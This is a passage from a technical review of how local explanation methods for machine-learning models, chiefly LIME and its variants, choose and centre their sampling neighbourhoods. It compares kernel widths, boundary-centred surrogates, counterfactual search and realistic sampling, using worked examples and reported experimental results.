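- RapidMiner's *Local Interpretation (LIME)*, part of a data-analysis platform, uses 0.2 · √d and describes this rule as derived from LIME.
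- DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around LIME in another software library, uses 25 for tables of any size. According to its documentation, LIME uses 25 for text and 0.25 for images.

With ten features and LIME's default bins, a width of 25 weights all points almost equally, since even a point that differs from x in every bin gets a weight of 0.99. LIME's default width is not very selective either. For any number of features, it gives a point that differs in every bin a weight of 0.41 and a typical sampled point a weight of about 0.51.

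The default width is therefore a convention that keeps the calculation from failing. An explainer without data cannot apply it properly, because when the bins are switched off, the 0.75 is measured in a dataset's standard deviations.

### What tabular LIME computes

LIME behaves differently from the cubic example when its bins are switched on, because the surrogate then receives only zeros and ones. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the resulting coefficients by letting the number of sampled points grow until random variation disappears, then solving the least-squares problem exactly.

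*Explaining the Explainer* does this for a linear f and a simplified LIME that weights points by their actual distance from x. If aⱼ is the slope of f in feature j, the result can be rearranged as follows:

coefficient of feature j = aⱼ · (mean of feature j inside the instance's bin − its mean outside)

Both means are taken over the weighted points. The coefficient is proportional to the gradient, and features that do not affect f have a coefficient of zero, as a user would hope. However, the bracketed term differs between features and depends on the width.

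One experiment used ten features and f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, so the first two features mattered equally and the other eight had no effect. At a width of 1, the coefficients of the first two were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero but the first was not. A feature's coefficient is zero when the weighted points centre on the middle of the instance's bin, because the means inside and outside the bin then coincide. As the width grows, the centre of the weighted points moves from the instance x towards the mean of the data. If the middle of the bin lies between the two, the coefficient will be zero at some width.

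The second paper analyses the program's real weights, which depend only on the number of bins that differ. Garreau and von Luxburg prove an explicit formula for any bounded f, leaving out the small penalty that LIME places on large coefficients. Their formula can be rearranged into another difference:

coefficient of feature j = weighted average of f over points in the instance's bin for feature j − weighted average of f over all other points

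For a linear f, the width now cancels out. All points outside the instance's bin for feature j have the same extra factor in their weights, so changing the width does not change their average. The same holds for any additive model, which is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. The cubic is additive, so with the default bins its coefficient would not depend on the width.

Additive models have a different problem, because the number of bins can hide a feature's influence. Suppose that incomes in the dataset are spread evenly between €10,000 and €50,000 and the program uses five bins. The applicant on €30,000 falls in the middle bin, where the mean is €30,000. The other four bins have means of €14,000, €22,000, €38,000 and €46,000, which also average €30,000. If the score is linear in income, the coefficient for income is zero, however steep the line. Garreau and von Luxburg produced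 this effect with a linear model of ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

The width matters when features interact. Suppose being in the applicant's income bin raises the score by 0.20 among people in the applicant's debt bin and lowers it by 0.20 among everyone else. At a width of 0.5, people in the applicant's debt bin make up 71% of the total weight, and the coefficient for income is +0.08. At the default width of 1.06, they make up only 34%, and the coefficient is −0.06, which is the wrong sign for people in the applicant's debt bin.

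Garreau and von Luxburg observed this kind of sign change when they used many widths to explain a smooth regression model trained on wine data. They call it worrying because a coefficient that changes sign can be large enough to appear among the top features that LIME displays.

### Coefficients that vanish and effects that are not there

Garreau and von Luxburg also state that all coefficients tend to zero as the width shrinks, and their wine experiment shows this. But the statement conflicts with their formula for linear models, which does not include the width. The likely explanation is LIME's default penalty, which adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the error it minimises. The theorem omits this penalty, but the experiments include it. At a width of 0.2, a point that differs from x in one bin has a weight of about 0.000004. Even 5,000 such points have a total weight of only 0.02,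 so the penalty outweighs the error and pushes the coefficients to zero.

Removing the penalty would not make very narrow kernels usable. *Explaining the Explainer* notes that with such kernels, the only points that still count lie in the same bins as x. These points are all represented by the same list of ones, so a constant fits them as well as any other surrogate. So a row of zeros at a narrow width, like the one *s-LIME* found, is no evidence that the features are unimportant.

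Tabular LIME can also give a feature a positive coefficient where the score is flat, if the model divides the inputs into rectangles, as decision trees do. Suppose a model gives a high score to people who earn around €30,000 and owe more than €50,000, and the same low score to everyone else. Around the applicant, who owes €10,000, the score is flat. Tabular LIME still gives income a positive coefficient, because some people in the applicant's income bin have the high score. With two features and default settings, the coefficient is 64% of what it would be for someone whose income and debt are both in the same bins as the high scores.

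The distance between the two debts does not affect this figure, because the weights depend only on how many bins differ. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect with a tree trained on a surface with a single bump. Instances that were far from the bump but aligned with it along one feature still received a high coefficient for that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg expect fewer such alignments when there are many features, and suggest that weights based on actual distances might reduce the problem.

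### The case for wide kernels and the case for narrow ones

Garreau and von Luxburg conclude from this analysis that users should choose large widths, and they consider the default satisfactory. A wide kernel avoids the range in which coefficients vanish. It also limits how much the explanation can change when f changes slightly. Their upper bound on this change contains the factor exp(1/(2w²)), which is 1.6 at a width of 1, 7.4 at a width of 0.5, and almost 3,000 at a width of 0.25.

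The drawback of a large width is that the explanation becomes less local. Garreau and von Luxburg acknowledge that at large widths the weighting becomes redundant. Each coefficient then compares the average output in one bin with the average output elsewhere, over the whole range of the other features. The applicant learns how people with similar incomes score in general, including people whose debts are very different from the applicant's.

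Others narrow the kernel to get an explanation that fits the individual case. Laugel's comparison of methods, for instance, included LIME-K, a version of LIME with a reduced width. In one of Kopper's simulations, a feature had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect beyond it. Widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the correct local slope. Larger widths gave an average of the two slopes, and smaller ones gave meaningless coefficients that varied widely between runs. The usable range shrank when the simulated pattern became more complicated.

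Kopper then explained a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. For a few days, a range of widths gave a stable and apparently local explanation. On one such day, temperature, wind speed and the weather situation were the most influential features at widths between 0.5 and 1. For many other days, no such range appeared. The selected features varied at small widths, and as soon as they stabilised, they were the ones that matter across the whole dataset.

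The two recommendations partly concern different versions of LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the version with bins, where narrowing the kernel can never make the neighbourhood smaller than a bin. With four bins per feature, each bin holds a quarter of the data, so a narrower kernel adds little detail and risks making coefficients vanish. Kopper switched the bins off, so the width directly controls how much of the curve the line has to fit. The cubic shows that advice to keep the kernel wide is much less convincing in that case.

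Molnar recommends trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense. This would reveal a reversal like the one in the cubic example, which a user would miss by running the method only once at the default width. But a user who keeps the explanation that looks most sensible may be choosing the one that matches their expectations, when they often want to find out whether the model does something unexpected. Automatic rules for choosing the width are meant to avoid this problem.

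### Sampling nearby instead of weighting

A narrow kernel is unreliable mainly because LIME samples points broadly and then gives most of them little weight. Ribeiro and colleagues describe drawing points both close to x and far from it, so only the weights make the explanation local. They considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of this weighting. With many features, however, hardly any of the points fall close to x.

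LEMON, a method from 2023, draws the points where the weights would have been high. It works as follows for an instance with d features:

1. The program draws d numbers from a standard normal distribution and divides them by the length of the resulting vector. This gives a random direction, with all directions equally likely.
2. It draws a distance r from x, with a probability proportional to K(r) · r^(d−1). K is the kernel the user wants, and the second factor accounts for the fact that larger spheres have more surface.
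3. It places a point at distance r from x in the chosen direction and queries f there. The surrogate is an ordinary linear fit in which all points count equally.

If K is constant, this produces points spread evenly through a ball. A bell-shaped kernel has no outer edge, so the program needs a cut-off. The example code in *lemon explainer*, the software package's page, sets the radius so that 99.9% of the bell curve lies inside it. With 13 features, the radius is about 5.9 times the kernel width. *GLIME*, a framework that covers LIME and five other methods, similarly builds the weights into the sampling distribution for LIME's lists of zeros and ones.

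The LEMON paper first compared LEMON with LIME on two artificial classifiers, one with a box-shaped positive region and one with a spherical one. The instance lay on the boundary, where only the first feature mattered. The paper then compared each surrogate's coefficients with the ideal ones as more features were added. At kernel widths between 0.1 and 0.4, LIME's explanations deteriorated noticeably once there were 10 to 20 features, and they showed many irrelevant features as important. LEMON's coefficients stayed close to the ideal.

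In a second test, they explained three kinds of model on three public datasets at six kernel widths. They measured the error of each surrogate on 50,000 new points around every instance. LEMON had the lower error in all 54 combinations, by 50.8% on average. The results for a random forest on a wine dataset with 13 features are typical:

| Kernel width | Error of LIME | Error of LEMON |
|---|---|---|
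| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.082 |
| 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.120 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.376 | 0.124 |
| 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.120 |

The test favours LEMON, because the new points come from the same distribution as the points LEMON was fitted to. LIME was fitted to a different distribution, because its weights multiply one that already thins out away from the data's average. In the cubic example, LIME's slope can never exceed 2, its value without weighting. A line fitted to points drawn directly from the kernel has no such limit. Its slope is 3σ²/2 − 1, which is 5 at σ = 2. At small widths the two distributions are nearly the same, so the gap is better evidence that LEMON uses its samples more efficiently. At large widths, part of the gap arises because the two methods explain different regions.

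At large widths, LEMON also generates points far outside the data. On a breast cancer dataset at LIME's default width, the generated points were on average 2,409 units from the instance, while the real data were on average 492 units away. For one of the models, a naive Bayes classifier, LEMON's error at this width was 0.001. At every smaller width, LEMON's error was between 0.006 and 0.263, and LIME's was 0.490 or less. LEMON's close fit at the default width is of no use to a patient or a doctor because it describes the model's answers for inputs unlike any real case.

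Sampling nearby therefore makes narrow kernels practical, but the user still has to choose the width. When there are many features, samples spread evenly through the chosen region concentrate near its edge. In a 13-dimensional ball, half of them lie in the outermost 5% of the radius, so the surrogate mostly reflects the model's behaviour there. LEMON's sampling step needs no dataset, which suits the fully agnostic setting, although the package's example code passes one to the explainer. Someone without data would have to choose both the radius and the scale of each feature.

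The choice of width is also easier if the surrogate can bend. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines sampling from a ball with a surrogate made of several straight pieces, and aims for a closer local fit than a single line can give. For the cubic, such a surrogate could cover a wide region and still show that the output decreases near x and increases further out. The explanation would be longer, because it would give several slopes and the points where they change instead of a single number per feature.

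## Whether to centre the neighbourhood on the instance or on the decision boundary

LEMON and narrow versions of LIME concentrate on points close to x. If the model refuses an applicant by a wide margin, it may also refuse everyone close to them, and a sample of those people cannot show what separates refusal from acceptance. Some methods therefore centre the neighbourhood on the nearest part of the decision boundary. Their samples contain both classes, but the explanation describes the model's decisions about people who differ from the applicant.

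### What each centre shows

The model from the earlier example accepts anyone with at least €1,000 of extra savings or at least two extra quarters in the job, and it returns only a class. It refuses every point within a radius of 0.9 of the applicant, so both slopes are zero. Within a radius of 1.5, it accepts 11% of the points, which gives savings a slope of 0.23.

With more features, acceptances become very rare. Suppose x has 20 features and lies one unit from a flat boundary. In a ball of radius 1.5 around x, only about one point in 3,900 lies beyond the boundary, so a sample of 5,000 will contain one or two acceptances.

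The problem is smaller if the model returns a score, because scores can vary among people it refuses. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, argue that an explanation of a classifier should still ignore the scores. Someone refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have lowered their estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but they probably do care what would have changed the decision. Developers also tend to train classifiers to get the class right, so the scores are often poor estimates of real probabilities. And a score can combine the influence of several nearby parts of the boundary without representing any of them accurately.

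These arguments are weaker when the score itself has consequences, for instance if the bank uses it to set an interest rate. They also matter less to a developer who wants to know why the model gave this applicant 0.40 instead of 0.35. In both cases, x is the natural centre.

The two centres can even give a feature opposite signs. In the cubic example, f(z) = z³ − z with x = 0, suppose the class changes once f reaches 1, at z ≈ 1.32. The slope is −1 at x and about +4.3 at the boundary, and each value is correct at its own point.

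Vlassopoulos and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 features from a dataset of 303 heart patients and compared LIME with their own method, which fits a surrogate around the nearest boundary point. For one patient, the boundary surrogate gave the number of major blood vessels a large positive influence on the predicted risk of heart disease, while LIME gave it a large negative one. This patient's values also had to change much further to reach the boundary in the direction of LIME's coefficients than in the direction of the boundary surrogate's. Over the whole dataset, however, the average distance to the boundary was 1.30 in LIME's direction and 1.18 in the other method's, so a conflict as sharp as this patient's is probably unusual.

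### Growing Spheres

An explainer without data has to find the boundary by querying the model. Laugel does this with Growing Spheres, which needs only the predicted class:

1. The program draws n points evenly from a ball of radius η around x and queries the model at each.
2. If any of them belongs to another class, the program halves η and draws again, until the ball contains only the class of x.
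3. It then draws n points from the layer between η and η + w, then from the next layer of width w, and so on outwards.
4. It stops at the first layer that contains another class and keeps the closest such point.
5. To make the result easier to read, it resets features to their values in x, starting with the smallest change, and stops before the class would change back.

For the applicant with no extra savings, the search might start with η = 1.6 and w = 0.1. The first ball contains acceptances, so the program halves the radius to 0.8. It finds no acceptances there or in the layers up to 1.0. In the next layer it might find one at €1,020 of extra savings and 0.1 extra quarters in the job. It can reset the 0.1 quarters without losing the acceptance, but not the savings. The counterfactual is therefore €1,020 of extra savings, slightly more than the model requires.

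The result depends on the units of the features, because they determine which part of the boundary is nearest. It also becomes less accurate as the number of features grows. For a credit dataset with 20 features, Laugel used 5,000 points per layer and w = 0.1. With these settings and a flat boundary one unit away, the search would typically find its first acceptance only at a distance of about 1.4. That point would lie just behind the boundary, but about one unit sideways from the boundary's closest point to x.

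Laugel considers such errors less of a problem when the point is only the centre of a neighbourhood. That is true for a flat boundary, which has the same direction everywhere, but a curved boundary may have quite a different direction one unit further along.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues are more pessimistic, calling dense sampling from a sphere hopeless except with very few features. Their method draws lines from x to the nearest training examples of the other class and repeatedly halves each line to find where it crosses the boundary. The amount of work hardly depends on the number of features, but the method needs the training data.

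### Local Surrogate

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, use this search to place the neighbourhood. Their method is called Local Surrogate, and it is the one that Poyiadzi and colleagues refer to as GSLS. It has three steps:

1. The first four steps of Growing Spheres find a point just across the boundary.
2. The program draws N points evenly from a ball of radius r around that point and queries the model at each.
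3. It fits the surrogate g to these points, all with equal weight, and reads the explanation off its coefficients.

In the savings example, the ball is centred almost exactly on €1,000 of extra savings. With r = 0.5, the slope is 1.70 for savings and zero for time in the job. With r = 1, the slope for savings drops to 0.85, because the class still jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary but the points are spread over twice the distance. So when a model returns only a class, the size of the slopes reflects the radius, and only their direction describes the model.

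Poyiadzi and colleagues criticise the method for leaving the size of the ball undefined. They add that one boundary point may be too few when the boundary lies on several sides of x. In the savings example, the explanation omits the second route to acceptance, which is two more quarters in the job. LORE, which fits a decision tree, explores more of the surrounding boundary, but Poyiadzi and colleagues find that it does not clearly define "local".

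### The Local Fidelity score

To compare the two centres, Laugel and colleagues define a score for a surrogate g at an instance x:

LocalFid(x, g) = the AUC of g against f, over points drawn evenly from a ball of radius r_fid around x

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that g gives a higher value to a randomly chosen accepted point than to a randomly chosen refused one. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for a random one. The ball is centred on x for every method, including Local Surrogate, which takes its samples elsewhere.

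For a linear surrogate, the AUC depends only on the direction of the slopes. Laugel therefore prefers it to R², since the direction is the explanation. However, a surrogate can have an AUC of 1 even when its threshold is far from the real boundary.

The radius has to reach the decision boundary, because an AUC cannot be calculated with only one class. Queries do not reveal the exact distance to the boundary, but Growing Spheres can find a point of another class, and the distance to that point is an upper limit.

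An upper limit still leaves a wide choice of radius, and the score depends on that choice. In the savings example, a surrogate that uses only savings has no score in a ball of radius 0.9. It scores 1 at radius 1.5 but about 0.91 at radius 3, because the larger ball includes people whom the model accepts for their time in the job. Someone who wants to know the nearest route to acceptance would choose radius 1.5, while someone who wants to know both routes would choose radius 3. The score can therefore be used to rank surrogates within a given ball, but not to decide which neighbourhood to explain.

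### Tests on half-moons and real data

Laugel and colleagues first tested LIME on half-moons, an artificial dataset with two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest on it and drew LIME's linear boundary for three instances in different places. The three lines had similar slopes, although the nearest part of the forest's boundary ran in a different direction for each instance. For one, LIME's line rose where the nearest boundary fell. LIME's Local Fidelity was also lower in small balls than in large ones. Laugel and colleagues conclude that LIME tends to reproduce the boundary's overall shape, so features with global influence hide those that matter locally.

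A narrower kernel might have fixed this, so they also tested LIME-K, which is LIME with a kernel width tuned for each dataset. For another half-moons instance, reducing the width from 1.06 to 0.5 turned LIME's nearly horizontal line part of the way towards the steep local boundary. Local Surrogate, with r = 0.3, came much closer to that boundary. However, the two methods had about the same Local Fidelity at most radii, and Local Surrogate was ahead only in the smallest balls.

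*FAT Forensics* (2019), which presents a software toolbox for examining models, contains a similar example with a two-moons classifier. An almost vertical line would fit the local boundary, but a surrogate built like LIME's gives a tilted line because of how the data are distributed. Using a small decision tree as the surrogate instead gives a better fit without moving the centre of the neighbourhood.

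Laugel and colleagues then compared the three methods on four real datasets, using random forests of 200 trees. The table gives the average Local Fidelity over the test instances, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Dataset | Local Surrogate | LIME-K | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.96 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.07) |
| Breast cancer | 0.96 (0.02) | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.86 (0.07) |
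| Credit | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.67 (0.21) |
| Online news | 0.79 (0.07) | 0.67 (0.10) | 0.64 (0.10) |
| Tennis matches | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.83 (0.13) | 0.85 (0.12) |

Local Surrogate has the highest average on every dataset. Tuning the kernel gives nearly the same result as moving the centre on half-moons, but it helps little on the real datasets, where Local Surrogate stays between 0.09 and 0.15 ahead. Local Surrogate's scores also vary less between instances. LIME does well where the local boundary resembles the global one and badly elsewhere, which may explain why its scores vary so much on the credit data.

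The size of the balls used to compute these scores is unclear. The 2018 paper gives an evaluation radius of 0.05 for the table but 0.2 in its discussion of half-moons, both as fractions of the largest distance between x and the data. Laugel's thesis reports the same scores but gives 0.3 in the experiment's description and 0.05 in the caption. The two texts also name different credit datasets, one on credit card clients and one on German borrowers. The radius matters because LIME's scores on half-moons changed with it, and a radius of 0.05 will often be too small to reach the boundary. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that such a radius makes the score less relevant and leave the problem to later work.

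The tennis result is also odd. LIME-K scores below LIME, although a search over widths that included the default should have done at least as well.

Still, the comparison is evidence for centring the neighbourhood on the boundary, since Local Surrogate outperforms LIME in balls around x and not just in its own sampling region. It does not show that LIME explains the scores badly, because LIME fits a line to the scores and the test only measures how well that line separates the classes.

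### The counterfactual as the most local surrogate

Laugel also examined how complex a surrogate has to be. For one half-moons instance and a support vector machine (a classifier that can learn curved boundaries), Laugel looked for the simplest surrogate with a Local Fidelity of at least 0.95 in balls of four sizes:

| Radius, as a share of the largest distance | Simplest adequate surrogate |
|---|---|
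| 0.94 | decision tree with 31 nodes |
| 0.51 | decision tree with 19 nodes |
| 0.30 | decision tree with 7 nodes |
| 0.26 | straight line |

A smaller ball contains less of the boundary, so a simpler surrogate can follow it. The evidence comes from a single instance, and Laugel says more experiments are needed to confirm the pattern.

If the ball shrinks until it only just touches the boundary, the only part of the boundary left inside it is next to the nearest counterfactual. Laugel therefore describes a counterfactual as the most local version of a surrogate explanation. The geometry supports this for a smooth boundary, because the shortest line from x to the boundary meets it at a right angle. The slopes of a linear surrogate fitted around the meeting point are also at a right angle to the boundary, so they point in the same direction as the counterfactual change.

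At a corner of the decision boundary, the nearest counterfactual and the surrogate's slopes need not agree. Suppose a model accepts only applicants who have both €1,000 of extra savings and two extra quarters in the job. The nearest counterfactual changes savings by 1 and employment by 2, in units of €1,000 and one quarter. A surrogate fitted to a small circle around that corner, in the same units, gives both features the same slope because the accepted points fill one quadrant of the circle. Decision trees and random forests have many such corners.

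If a linear surrogate fits well throughout a region, it can also be useful beyond the single instance, because the same direction of change leads other people in that region to the boundary. Laugel calls this the generalisation of an explanation and suggests that it helps users apply what they have learned to similar cases. A counterfactual alone does not indicate how far it generalises.

White and Garcez combine counterfactuals with a local regression in a method called CLEAR. They follow the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a satisfactory explanation answers a set of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An applicant could then ask what would happen with €500 or €2,000 more in savings, as well as what smallest change would get them accepted.

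### When the nearest boundary is an accident of training

The nearest boundary may belong to one of the isolated pockets in which counterfactuals are unjustified. A surrogate centred there describes a quirk that may have little to do with how the model treats real borrowers.

Laugel used the training data to find out how common these pockets are. The test works as follows:

1. The program samples a ball around x that reaches to the nearest training example of the other class, counting only examples that the model classifies correctly.
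2. It keeps the sampled points that f puts in that other class, and links any two that are closer together than a small distance ε.
3. Points that a chain of links connects to the training example are justified.
4. If other groups of points remain, the program samples further out, towards more distant training examples. A group that stops growing without reaching one is an unjustified pocket.

With random forests, 37% of the test instances on half-moons had at least one pocket nearby, as did 63% on the Boston housing data and 93% on the German credit data. With support vector machines, the shares were 0%, 29% and 76%. Many instances can lie near the same pocket, so these figures don't show how many pockets there were.

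Overfitting partly causes these pockets. In a forest of three trees, limiting tree depth to 10 levels joined one pocket to the rest of its class. But a classifier that copies the class of the nearest training example overfits heavily and has no pockets. We therefore cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether its boundary is free of them.

Laugel compared three counterfactual methods on high-risk instances from five datasets, using a random forest for each dataset. The table shows the share of justified counterfactuals, with the average distance from x in brackets.

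| Dataset | Version of LORE | Hill-climbing | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 83% (1.19) | 83% (0.45) | 67% (0.48) |
| Boston housing | 100% (1.58) | 86% (1.99) | 84% (0.84) |
| German credit | 100% (1.57) | 65% (1.78) | 59% (0.82) |
| Online news | 77% (1.74) | 46% (1.81) | 30% (1.68) |
| Criminal reoffending | 98% (1.23) | 91% (0.89) | 70% (0.70) |

Growing Spheres finds the counterfactuals closest to x on four of the five datasets, but has the lowest share of justified counterfactuals on all five. Laugel sees a trade-off between closeness and justification, but distance cannot fully explain the results. On the news data, the version of LORE finds counterfactuals only slightly further from x than those of Growing Spheres, and they are justified more than twice as often. Hill-climbing's counterfactuals are further away than either method's, yet a much smaller share of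 them are justified than of LORE's. LORE looks for a counterfactual that changes few features, which may matter as much as distance.

A high score from the model does not guarantee that a point lies outside a pocket either. The hill-climbing method moves towards points that the model assigns to the other class with more confidence, and it still ends up in pockets.

Local Surrogate starts with the same search as Growing Spheres, so its centre can land in a pocket just as often. How much this matters depends on the radius. A surrogate fitted in a ball much larger than the pocket mostly reflects the surrounding boundary, while one fitted in a smaller ball describes the pocket. Fitting the surrogate at several radii could reveal that the centre is in a pocket, because the slopes should change once the ball is larger than the pocket. The slopes can also change because the boundary is curved, so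 the check is not conclusive.

Even without a pocket, the far side of the nearest boundary may contain little data. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) argues that the distance to the boundary must be considered with the local support for the target class, meaning how much data of that class lies nearby. An explainer that can only query the model can estimate the distance but not the support.

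Replying about the counterfactual digits, Laugel argues that an explanation should describe the classifier's decision and not the reality it approximates. This suits an auditor, who wants to know if the bank would accept an applicant for no sound reason. A method that avoided pockets would hide that fault. But the argument serves an applicant poorly if they spend a year saving to reach such a pocket, because no comparable borrower supports the acceptance there and it may disappear the next time the bank's supplier retrains the model.

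### Bracketing the boundary with adversarial pairs

A more recent method replaces the single boundary point with many. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, rely on adversarial attacks, which are searches for a very small change to an input that makes a model predict another class. The name is short for Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation. To explain a prediction, the program takes these steps:

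1. It adds random noise to x to create 150 starting points, none more than 0.2 from x after the features have been standardised.
2. From each starting point, an attack finds a point just across the boundary.
3. A second attack starts from that new point and crosses back to the original class. The results of the two attacks form a pair with the boundary between them.
4. The program fits a logistic regression, a linear model for predicting classes, to the 300 points in the pairs.

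The sample contains equal numbers from both sides of the boundary, however far x is from it. The pairs also trace a stretch of the boundary, which partly answers the objection that one point is too few. But all the attacks start close to x, so they will probably miss a second route to acceptance on the other side.

Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE, each with a different attack, on three kinds of neural network and six datasets. They measured fidelity with R², comparing the surrogate's probabilities with the network's at points near the instance. They measured stability by moving the instance slightly and calculating the overlap between the five most important features before and after, where 1 means the same five features. The table gives averages over the 18 networks for ABLE with the attack that scored highest on fidelity, ABLE with the only attack that works by queries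 alone, and three competing methods.

| Method | Fidelity (R²) | Stability (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD, which uses gradients | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump, which uses only queries | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| CALIME, which uses a reference dataset | 0.612 | 0.435 |

One version of ABLE or another had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 networks. But three of the four attacks need the model's gradients, so an explainer in the fully agnostic setting can only use HopSkipJump. The HopSkipJump version beat every competitor for 12 of the 18 networks. Its average stability was slightly below GLIME's, although Khadka and colleagues describe all their versions as more stable than the competitors on average.

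The fidelity figures overstate the advantage of centring on the boundary. Khadka and colleagues scored each competing method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points lie within 0.2 of the instance, while LIME draws its points from a much wider area, where it is harder to fit the model with any linear surrogate. Averaged over its four versions, ABLE's fidelity fell from 0.908 at a radius of 0.2 to 0.890 at a radius of 1.0. That decline is too small to explain the gap between ABLE and LIME, but a fair comparison would score both methods on the same points, as Local Fidelity does.

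Working by queries alone also takes longer. ABLE with HopSkipJump took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. Khadka and colleagues point out that one version of ABLE needs only 300 queries, whereas LIME typically needs 5,000, but the 300-query version uses gradients.

ABLE is as vulnerable to pockets as Growing Spheres is. As Laugel notes, an adversarial attack and a search for the nearest counterfactual solve the same mathematical problem and differ mainly in their purpose. If the smallest change that flips the class leads into a pocket, many of ABLE's pairs may lie on either side of that pocket's edge. The surrogate could then have high fidelity and stability while describing a region that contains no training example of the class predicted there.

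## Which points count as neighbours: realistic data, masked images and edited text

A neighbourhood with a sensible centre and radius can still consist mostly of cases that could never occur, because a point's values can be close to those of x even when no real case could have all of them at once.

### A circle of impossible applicants

Suppose the bank's form asks for gross pay and take-home pay. Let u be an applicant's gross pay and v their take-home pay, each measured in standard deviations from its value in x. Tax rules link the two, so suppose u and v differ by at most 0.1 for any real person. If we plot v against u, real applicants then lie in a narrow diagonal strip through x.

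If the explainer samples evenly from a circle of radius 1 around x, 9% of the points fall in the strip. The other 91% are impossible, such as people with much higher gross pay than x but lower take-home pay. With ten features that form five such pairs, only about one point in 8,700 is possible, so a sample of 5,000 will probably contain none. To fit inside the strip, the circle would need a radius of 0.07, and few models change much over so short a distance.

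Three different models can treat real applicants almost identically here:

- Model A gives the score u.
- Model B gives the score v.
- Model C gives the score 3u − 2v.

For real applicants, B differs from A by at most 0.1 and C by at most 0.2. But a linear surrogate fitted to the whole circle has slopes of 1 and 0 for A, 0 and 1 for B, and 3 and −2 for C. Someone reading the explanation for C would conclude that higher take-home pay counts against an applicant.

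These models are at least simple outside the strip. A neural network's behaviour there may be unrelated to how it treats real applicants, so an explanation that relies on unrealistic queries can be misleading about real cases. *Position* (2026), which treats explanation as a causal problem, argues that LIME's attributions often fail for this reason, because LIME varies each feature independently.

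### Drawing neighbours from data

The obvious remedy is to take the neighbours from a dataset. Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, replace LIME's sampling with a generator built from the data on which f was trained. Their simplest generator for tables works like this:

1. The program collects all training examples within a distance r of x.
2. It picks one of them at random and adds a little bell-shaped noise to obtain a new point.
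3. It creates a batch of such points, queries f at each and fits the surrogate.
4. It adds more batches and refits until the coefficients and the error settle down.

Botari and colleagues tested this on points scattered closely along a spiral. They trained a neural network to predict the length of the spiral up to a point from its coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and it did so almost perfectly on test data (R² = 0.999). They then used MeLIME and LIME to explain the network's prediction at (0, 8), where the spiral runs nearly horizontally. Along the curve there, the length grows by about 1 for each unit that x₁ falls, while x₂ hardly changes. A good explanation should therefore rank x₁ first and give it a negative sign. MeLIME's explanation did, but LIME's gave high importance to x₂.

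A likely reason is that changing x₂ alone leads off the curve and into the gap between two arms of the spiral, where the network had no training data. The next arm inwards, if the data include it, passes through (0, 1.6), where the length is about 2, compared with about 32 at (0, 8). If the network joins the two arms smoothly, its output has to rise by an average of nearly 5 per unit of x₂, which makes x₂ look far more important than x₁.

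The example is artificial and covers one instance, but the correct answer is known. It also favours realistic sampling, since nobody needs the length of a spiral at a point off the spiral.

MeLIME still requires a radius, r, and produces no neighbours if no training example lies within it. The amount of noise also matters. In the pay example, noise of half a standard deviation in each feature would again push most of the points out of the strip. For data with many features, Botari and colleagues offer two generators that compress each example into a few numbers, vary those numbers, and convert the result back. For text, another generator replaces a word with one that appears in similar contexts.

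Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019), in *ALIME*, keep the random perturbations but change their weights. They train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs and reconstruct them, and use it as the weighting function. They report better stability and local fidelity than LIME on several datasets. But reweighting can only favour realistic points already in the sample, so it doesn't help if there are none.

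Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, try to respect the reasons why features go together. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with a high-school education. LIME might blame the refusal mainly on education, after querying the model about 24-year-olds with doctorates. Their method, CALIME, avoids such neighbours in three steps:

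1. The program runs a causal discovery algorithm on a reference dataset. The algorithm estimates which features influence which others, for example that age influences education.
2. For each feature with no cause among the others, the program learns a distribution. For every other feature, it learns a formula that predicts the feature from its causes.
3. To create a neighbour, it changes some of the features that have no causes and recalculates whatever depends on them.

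Education can then change only if age does. The algorithm assumes that no hidden factor influences two features at once and that the dataset is not a selective sample. A bank's records probably violate both assumptions, because family background can affect both education and income, and the records cover only people who applied.

Cinquini and Guidotti report that CALIME was more faithful and more stable than LIME on five datasets. In a later comparison, Khadka and colleagues also found CALIME more faithful, but less stable. Its explanations changed far more than LIME's when the instance moved slightly, so realistic neighbours evidently do not guarantee a stable explanation.

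### Making Shapley values local

KernelSHAP can also produce impossible people, because it combines some of x's values with values from other people. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) reduce this problem in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* by drawing the other values mainly from people similar to x.

A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between f(x) and an average prediction. To calculate it, the program needs the average prediction v(S) when it keeps only a set S of the instance's features and takes the rest from reference cases z₁, z₂ and so on. The Shapley value of a feature is the average increase in v(S) when the feature joins a randomly chosen set of the others. In the neighbourhood version, each reference case has a weight wᵢ:

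v(S) = Σ wᵢ · f(S from x, the rest from zᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

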